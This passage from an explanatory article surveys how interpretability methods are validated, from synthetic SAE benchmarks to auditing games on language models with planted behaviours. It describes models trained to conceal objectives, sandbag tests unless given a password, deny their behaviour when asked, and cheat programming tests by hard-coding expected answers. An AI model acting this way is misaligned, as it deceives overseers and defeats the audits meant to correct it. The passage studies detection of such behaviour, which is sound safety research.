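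One experiment copied lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. They found that 1,560 transistors were needed for all three games, 1,565 for none, and 385 for only one or two. The transistors needed for only one game carry out simple operations such as addition, which aren't specific to any game, but the results made some of them look like "Donkey Kong transistors".

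Other tools gave similarly misleading results. The activity of several transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them directly controlled it. Granger causality, which looks for influence by testing whether one signal helps predict another, found some real connections. But in Pitfall it missed a connection that certainly exists, from the accumulator (where the chip keeps intermediate results) to the registers.

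Nothing in these results looked wrong. The chip's activity resembled recordings from real brains, and Jonas and Kording could recognise the mistakes only because they knew how the chip worked. They argue that scientists should try their methods on systems like this first, because a method that can't explain a simple processor is unlikely to explain a brain. They also warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains.

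### Building a known answer

For SAEs, researchers don't even need a working system. They can produce artificial activations that fit the theory of superposition exactly:

1. Choose the feature directions, usually random vectors of length 1.
2. Choose how often each feature fires and how strongly.
3. For each artificial activation, draw at random which features fire, multiply their directions by their strengths, and add them up.
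4. Train an SAE on the activations alone, without the list of directions.
5. Compare the directions the SAE has learned with the true ones.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each true feature fᵢ, the researcher looks for the closest latent direction dⱼ:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

An SAE can reconstruct activations well but recover the true features badly. For example, suppose "praise" points along (1, 0) and "horror film" along (0, 1). When both fire with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). A single latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs this activation perfectly and is sparser than using two latents. But its cosine similarity to each true feature is only 0.71, and either label, "praise" or "horror film", would be wrong.

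### Recovering 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues ran this experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Earlier synthetic tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for real models often have 32 times as many latents as dimensions or more. The features fired independently of each other, with strengths around 1, and the researchers tried two settings for how often:

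- **Constant rates.** Every feature fires with probability 0.00625, so about 20 fire at once (3,200 × 0.00625).
- **Long-tailed rates.** The commonest features fire on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. The average is still about 20 at once. This is closer to real models, where most latents fire rarely.

The four SAE designs tested differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. All four had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which are the correct numbers for the synthetic data, though nobody knows the correct numbers for a real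 model.

With constant rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none, even though their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With long-tailed rates, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The features they recovered were nearly all among the most frequent.

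SAEs tend to learn frequent features over rare ones because training minimises the average error. Leaving out a feature that fires with probability p and typical strength a adds about p × a² to this error. If the strengths are similar, leaving out the most common feature therefore adds about 20,000 times as much error as leaving out the rarest. Under these long-tailed rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%, so an SAE can leave out most of the features and still reconstruct most of the activation.

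Frequency can't explain the failures with constant rates, though, because every feature was equally common there. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its limit applies to every activation, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data. TopK's success also makes it harder to blame the other failures on 3,200 features overlapping too much in 100 dimensions for any method to separate them.

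We don't know whether TopK also recovers more features in real models, so its advantage on synthetic data isn't enough reason for everyone to use it. Korznikov and colleagues think the advantage is an artifact of the simple setup, because on real activations the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs. This argument is weak, since the comparison relied on the usual scores, which by their own account don't show whether an SAE has found the model's features.

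### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Real features don't fire independently. For example, a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes such dependencies. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. Weaker random correlations link features across the trees. On average, about 34 features fire at once.

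Features also overlap less than in the 100-dimensional experiment. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions.

They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real model has more features than any SAE has latents. Two measures then compare the result with the truth:

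- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** This pairs latents with features one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. Two latents can't both get credit for the same feature.
- **F1.** This treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

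If a latent fires on 100 activations, 80 of which contain the feature, its precision is 0.8. If 160 activations contain the feature in total, the latent's recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. F1 measures whether latents fire on the right activations, while MCC measures whether they point in the right directions.

The best SAE design, Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes averaged 0.974. The probes had an unfair advantage because they were trained on the true labels, but their scores show that the activations contained the information needed to identify the features. Allowing more latents to fire at once raised recall and lowered precision, as it does in SAEs trained on real models.

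The most worrying result came from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs tested, but poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery but poor reconstruction. Choosing between the two by explained variance would therefore have favored the design that was worse at recovering the known features.

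To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs, as expected, but for Matching Pursuit it raised explained variance while MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one by one, which seems to let the SAE use accidental overlaps to fit the rest of the activation, improving the reconstruction without finding the features. The researchers could see this only because they knew the true features and could change the overlap, and neither is possible with a language model.

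Studies can disagree about which design is best even when the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, with their own training settings and a slightly different measure of similarity. With 20 active latents, TopK had the highest average similarity, at 0.64, and Matryoshka had the lowest, at 0.31, just below BatchTopK at 0.32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they found Matryoshka clearly better than BatchTopK. Both studies found that a design can have high explained variance and still recover the features poorly. In the run by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK's explained variance was 0.80 despite its low similarity.

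### Testing the quality scores themselves

Explained variance is only one of the scores that researchers use to choose between SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin audited six others from SAEBench. Four of them resemble scores described earlier: auto-interpretability, causal editing, sparse probing, and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The other two switch off latents and watch what happens to probes:

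- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased probe, such as one that learned to recognise doctors from data in which all the doctors were men. The test switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one probe for each of several professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the others.

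The simplest test was to score one SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the five scores was noise. If two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by more than about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is large because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

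| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Causal editing, both parts averaged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
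| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Papers that propose new SAE designs often rely on small improvements, which could easily be noise for several of these scores. On sparse probing with one latent, for example, a difference between two SAEs needs to exceed 0.03 to be meaningful, because that was the gap between a fully trained SAE and one with frozen random directions.

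A score with low noise can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean the SAEs were getting worse. At the standard setting of N = 10, TPP rose but SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. The test is valid only if training improves an SAE's features. Nobody can verify this on a real model, but it would be strange if the features were better near the start of training than at the end.

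The scores also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average correlation between scores was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. On these similar SAEs, sparse probing with 1 latent and sparse probing with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs, each correlation is imprecise, and if the similar SAEs were equally good, there would be no correct order. But developers mostly compare similar SAEs, and the choice of score or random seed can determine which of those ranks first. On several scores, including SCR with N = 10, a different SAE ranked first in each of three training runs.

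Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the quality of an SAE is known, so that the test wouldn't depend on any assumption about training. The audit compared 35 trained SAEs of five designs. The table gives the rank correlation between the SAEs' scores and their MCC, which should be close to 1 for a good score.

| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
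| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its accuracy saturated with 16 latents. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

With N = 500, SCR tended to be higher for worse SAEs. Its result with N = 10 was good, but even then 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built by hand, with latents that matched the true features exactly. TPP had almost no relation to quality at its standard setting of N = 10. Its correlation with quality was higher (0.42) when the test used rare features that the SAEs were too small to have latents for, which suggests that TPP measures something other than quality.

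Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. On the four very different SAEs, sae-probes scores differed between SAEs by five to seven times as much as they fluctuated during training, compared with only 1.8 times for auto-interpretability. But sae-probes still separated similar SAEs poorly. Reconstruction error had the highest ratio, 14, though the Matching Pursuit result shows that it can be badly misleading.

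Another of Chanin's experiments shows that the better scores can fail to detect serious damage to an SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent fired on the same text as before but had some other latent's direction. The directions therefore no longer matched what the latents responded to. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and auto-interpretability at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. Causal editing, which uses the directions, dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. SCR and TPP also detected the damage, dropping to about zero. Anyone who plans to use an SAE's directions, for instance to change a model's behaviour, needs at least one score that depends on them.

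The synthetic test could not cover auto-interpretability or causal editing, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to label and no model whose answers an edit could change.

### Networks with known circuits

Artificial activations also can't test whether a method correctly describes a computation, because no network computes anything from them. That test requires a network whose circuit (the components and connections that carry out a task) is already known.

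Researchers can test an interpretability method on a transformer whose algorithm they wrote themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the ground truth. But most of the weights in these networks are zero and no features are in superposition, so an interpretability method could succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks.

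Training a network normally on the same task would make it realistic, but then nobody could be sure which algorithm it had learned. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 ordinary-looking transformers, which they had trained while forcing each one to follow a known circuit. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2.

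Gupta and colleagues trained their networks using interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces one component's activations with those it has on a second input. If the component implements a step in the program, the network's output should change just as the program's output does when the same swap is made at that step. An existing method trained networks to meet this condition but did not constrain the components outside the circuit, so a network meant to compute 3x + 2 in one component could do part of the calculation elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 networks they studied most closely until it passed both tests on all validation examples.

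They then tested how well five circuit-finding methods recovered the known connections. ACDC, which finds connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

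The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfect scores, which would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. They also acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output, although many researchers consider this test unreliable.

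The networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them because the networks have too few features. They argue that a method that fails on these networks won't work on large language models either. That is plausible for most failures, but a method could fail here because of the small gradients and still work on a normally trained model.

### Attribution maps with a known answer

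Testing attribution methods requires another kind of known answer, which is how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Several early tests tried to establish this by designing the images. One pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, so that an attribution map should highlight the object when the network classifies the object, and the background when it classifies the scene. Such tests work only if the network relies on what the designer intended, so they again confuse what is true of the data with what is true of the model.

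Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead get the answer from the network itself. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images in which the species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw one without its wings and leave no hole or blur. The importance of part j is then

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If removing the wings lowers the network's score for the right species from 0.9 to 0.3, the wings get 0.6. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations.

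The formula is the same as for word deletion, the crudest attribution method, but it is more trustworthy here because the altered input looks natural. It still removes only one part at a time, though. Suppose the beak and the wings would each be enough to identify the species. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, and a method that sensibly divided the credit between them would count as wrong. Even with complete control over the data, the true attribution depends on which definition someone chooses.

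### Whether easy cases are informative

The main objection to synthetic tests of SAEs is that they assume the theory under test. Researchers construct the artificial activations as sums of feature directions. Real models may represent some concepts differently, for instance along curves or in several dimensions, and nobody knows how many features they have or how strongly these overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept these points and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

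They reply that assuming linear features favours the SAEs. Nonlinear features could explain an SAE's poor results on a language model, but not on synthetic data, where SAEs work under the conditions they were designed for and still fail to recover all the features. So at least part of the problem lies with the SAEs.

This is a good argument, but it works only for failures, since an SAE that recovered every synthetic feature might still fail on a real model. It also requires the synthetic case to be easier in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make the task harder, which is probably right for correlations between features. But their features probably overlap much more than those in a real model, and less overlap would make the task easier. Their figure of 7–9% therefore shows that an SAE can miss nearly every feature while explaining a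 respectable share of the variance, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much SAEs miss in language models.

The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 imperfect ones, and that one counterexample is enough to show that a high SCR doesn't guarantee a good SAE. The favourable result for sparse probing depends much more on whether the synthetic data resembles a real model. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the benchmark, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. The correlation between sparse probing and MCC among the trained SAEs was 1.00, 0.00 and 0.90 respectively. Each variant had only five trained SAEs. Chanin attributes the zero to an unusual relation between sparsity and quality in that variant, not to a fault in the score, but nobody knows which variant is closest to a language model.

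## Language models with planted behaviours

Tests on synthetic activations and small networks with known circuits do not show whether a method would work on a full-sized language model. Researchers can train an ordinary language model to have a behaviour they choose, then check the method's results against that behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The rest of the model remains as unknown as before, so the planted behaviour provides only partial ground truth.

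### How to plant a behaviour and test for it

Researchers usually start from a finished chat model and train it a little further, which they call fine-tuning. Suppose they want a model that favours Italian dishes whenever a conversation turns to food, one of the behaviours that Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted. They have three main options:

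- They can train on demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant already recommends risotto to everyone.
- They can train on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and advertisements that imply the preference without showing a conversation.
- They can train on preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one question, say a risotto and a curry, and training raises the probability of the risotto relative to the curry. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

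Planting a behaviour can involve a lot of data. For each behaviour, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used either 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Planted behaviours need to be checked, because if a behaviour is barely present, a method that reports nothing may be right, yet the test will still count a miss. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measure how often the behaviour appears with its trigger and how often it appears without it, since a model that shows the behaviour without the trigger has learned something other than what was intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a similar check to 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour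 on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its increase over the original model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

The test should also be blind. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour uses the method and writes down a hypothesis, and someone who does know the behaviour marks it. A second investigator does the same using only a chat window. The difference between their marks is the method's contribution.

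### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this procedure into a contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what the red team had planted, and three of them found it. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, whose active latents helped reveal the objective.

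Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the sample is small. On its own, this result is consistent with any true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result concerns only one objective. A team also can't repeat the exercise, because once it has learned the answer it is no longer blind.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers avoided the last problem by giving the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

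A game can't reveal false alarms if its only model has the behaviour that investigators are looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included models that weren't trained to sandbag, which means to hide an ability during a test. The red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models. It could also give any of these five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours to chat with the models, read transcripts and run probes for deception.

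The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The probes did better than the transcripts and gave the right signal on one sandbagger, but they also produced false alarms, some caused by double negatives. In a second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

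If the game had contained only sandbaggers, a team that flagged every model as a sandbagger would have scored 100%. Taylor and colleagues also ran an easier trial game, and they say that ten models in total are too few for any statistical guarantee.

### Activation oracles

Planted secrets have become the standard test for a newer kind of tool. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations. The user writes a question to the oracle and puts a placeholder token in front of it. At an early layer, the oracle adds the activation v under study to its own activation h at the placeholder:

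h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations of any size can be used. Training used about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a text, answering questions about the instructions a model had received, and identifying the words just before or after the activation.

The hardest test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word is not in the input, so an oracle can't succeed by reconstructing the text. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%.

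Those are real improvements, but an oracle with 21% accuracy is usually wrong, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. On a model with no planted word to check against, a user couldn't tell which answers to discard.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on many planted behaviours. Its 14 behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, through either demonstrations or documents. They then gave the models either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour when asked, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

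The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. It writes up to 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another language model counts the run as a success if any guess matches. The comparison includes 11,648 runs, 16 for each model and configuration.

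| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening is fixed, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three prompting tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. They make the model write something other than a normal reply, for instance by giving it plain text to continue. The helper model supplies up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

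Five configurations used the model's internals. Two steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it wrote. The others used an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows the tokens a middle-layer activation would predict if it came from the last layer. On models with the weaker training against confession, these five configurations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents, and left it at about 34% when they had used demonstrations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points respectively.

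An agent with ten guesses could name a common fault like flattery by luck. Comparing its success rate with that of a chat-only agent allows for this, much as comparison with random copies does in a null test. But beating the chat-only agent does not show that an interpretability tool was needed. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI. In one version of that model, the chat-only agent found it in 1 run out of 16, the agent with an SAE in 8 and the agent with an activation oracle in 14. Agents with either of two prompting tools found it in 15.

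### Evidence that investigators can't use

Before these runs, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools in a way that used fewer resources. They gave a judge a tool's output and the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One planted model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These latents are an excellent clue to someone who already knows the planted behaviour, but the agents asked some general questions about puzzles and coding and moved on.

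Sometimes the agents hardly used their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. In other cases the tool misled them, because models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents spent their time on those.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might have recognised the programming clue, so AuditBench could underrate the tools. But a judge who knows the answer will overrate them, because it is much easier to see that a clue fits a known behaviour than to infer the behaviour from the clue. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so the blind result is the better guide to how useful a tool is.

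### Traces of narrow training

So far the worry has been that tools do poorly. A different worry is that planted models make them look too good. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 33 planted models and the originals from which researchers had made them. They ran each pair on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

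δⱼ = average of (h_planted,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

If planting a behaviour only changed how a model responds to its trigger, δ should contain little about the topic, because the topic never came up. The researchers read δ in two ways: they converted it into tokens, and they added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. They call this combination the activation difference lens.

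The topic of the training was plainly visible in the tokens and the steered text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and when the researchers steered the model with δ and gave it an unrelated request, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. An AI investigator with these readings and five questions to the models identified at least the broad topic for 30 of the 33 (91%). The best chat-only investigator, with 50 questions, did so for 39%. With the readings and no questions, the figure was still 82%.

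Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document is about baking, so the model can predict the documents a little better by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the planted model's activation that lies along δ and replaced it with the original model's:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_planted, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

All three tested models became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the lean towards baking helps only on the training data. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on web text too, but replacements along unrelated directions did about as much harm.

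A planted test is too easy if a method can pass it by detecting this lean, such as a lean towards cake on text that doesn't mention cake, without identifying what triggers the behaviour or how the model produces it. Broad training, such as the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace, so a bad habit picked up during it probably couldn't be detected this way. The lens also requires a version of the model from before the training for comparison, which auditors may not have.

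Mixing unrelated text into the training documents is a partial remedy. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the traces shrank considerably. When the amounts of the two were equal, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. But the mixing also weakened some of the planting. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, lost its traces at the lowest dose of unrelated text but also absorbed the false facts less well.

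### The Model Organism Lottery

A behaviour can be harder to find simply because it is weaker, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold its strength constant. Szablewski and colleagues did this with 61 models. They planted three harmless behaviours: the taste for Italian food, the false facts about baking, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained each behaviour in seven ways. Six used demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh worked the behaviour into the preference pairs of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a fault.

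The researchers adjusted the training until all versions of the model trained to have a behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. They also made 96 distilled models, each by training a fresh model from a different family on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. Then they applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant that works better in early layers.

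The activation oracles' average accuracy shows how much the training method matters:

| How the model got its behaviour | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

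An oracle would seem decent if tested only on directly trained models, but nearly useless if tested only on those in the last row. There is no fixed order of difficulty to correct for, because the training method that gave the most readable models changed with the behaviour, the interpretability method and sometimes the base model. Chance in training seems a poor explanation for these differences, because retraining the baking models with the data in a different order changed little, although the researchers tried this for only one behaviour.

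Their result on unrelated data contradicts the remedy above. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores did tend to be lower. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues restored the behaviour to full strength after mixing, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the amount of planted data fixed. Weaker planting may therefore have caused some of the drop that Minder and colleagues found. This explanation would fit Llama best, since the other models lost less of the planted facts.

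All of these models come from base models with about a billion parameters. Nobody knows whether a distilled model resembles a naturally faulty one more closely than the others do, since it could be hard to interpret for reasons that don't apply to naturally faulty models.

Planted tests can also be unfairly hard. Wang and colleagues compared two of the baking models, both of which showed the behaviour 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens found more relevant tokens in the model that answered normally. Across 19 of the Lottery's models, the lens's success rose with the models' general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and the quality of their conversation (0.61). If a tool fails on a model that can barely hold a conversation, the cause may be the model's training.

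The pattern isn't universal. When Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients in a medical setting, the less damaged models revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. These are correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself hides the behaviour.

### What twenty successes prove

Suppose a method finds the planted behaviour in 20 models out of 20. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − m)²⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time comes from

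(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

With 95% confidence, the method misses at most about 14% of such behaviours. One miss in the 20 would raise this bound to about 22%. Lowering it to 1% would require testing 299 models with no misses.

Even the 14% bound assumes that the 20 models are independent draws from the behaviours that matter. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a method's success depended only on the behaviour, a perfect record would count as only 14 trials, and the bound would be 19% instead of 5%. The Lottery raises the same problem for training methods, because results from 20 models trained one way are weak evidence about a model trained another way. Testing more planted models also doesn't limit the miss rate for kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

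The calculation also covers only misses. Bounding false alarms takes a separate set of harmless models, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

### From planted to natural behaviours

The best argument for planted tests is that they use a real language model and can still prove an investigator wrong. Without them, nobody would have known that the sandbagging team had wrongly flagged three models. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) share the worry about obvious traces but offer further arguments for planted tests. Companies sell narrow fine-tuning to customers, so some deployed models resemble the planted ones. A future model that schemes against its developers might also show signs of scheming in unrelated conversations, in which case a test with conspicuous traces would be realistic.

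However, most faults in deployed models are not planted, and the evidence on these faults is discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* collected odd behaviours from real use and looked for their causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

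An AI predictor then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. It had access to the conversation and, in some conditions, to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text and back. The researchers chose these tools because each had already succeeded on planted models. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two models studied or for any of the three families of predictor.

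The likely reason is that a planted secret shows up as something foreign, such as a word that is active although nobody wrote it, so an investigator can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. This fits what Minder and colleagues found. In the Gemma example nothing is foreign, because the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the range is in the answer. The investigator needs the link between the names and the range, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

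The comparison is imperfect because the task changed along with the behaviours, from discovering a secret to predicting the effect of an edit. A predictor that has already read the conversation has less to gain from a tool. The researchers also barred tools that intervene on the model, since using them could come close to running the experiment itself. So the result doesn't show that these tools are useless on natural behaviours, but success on planted ones is weak evidence that they work there.

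## Diagnostics that need no known answer

Even when nobody has planted a known behaviour in the model, researchers can check a method's results for internal consistency and against the model itself. For example, they can check whether the shares in an attribution map sum to the total they are meant to explain, or measure how much of an activation an SAE fails to reconstruct. A bad result usually reveals a real fault, but a good one is harder to interpret because each check covers only one kind of failure.

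### Whether the shares add up

Completeness gives integrated gradients a built-in check, because it requires this residual to be zero:

residual = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) − (F(x) − F(x′))

On a computer, the integral becomes a sum over a limited number of steps between the baseline and the input, and a large residual means there were too few steps.

Suppose a model has one input, and its output rises one-for-one with that input up to 1 and then stays flat. Moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. A researcher who measures the sensitivity only at 2 gets zero, so the input receives no credit and the residual is −1. With four evenly spaced measurements between 0 and 2, two give a sensitivity of 1 and two give 0. The average is 0.5, so the input's share is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the residual is zero.

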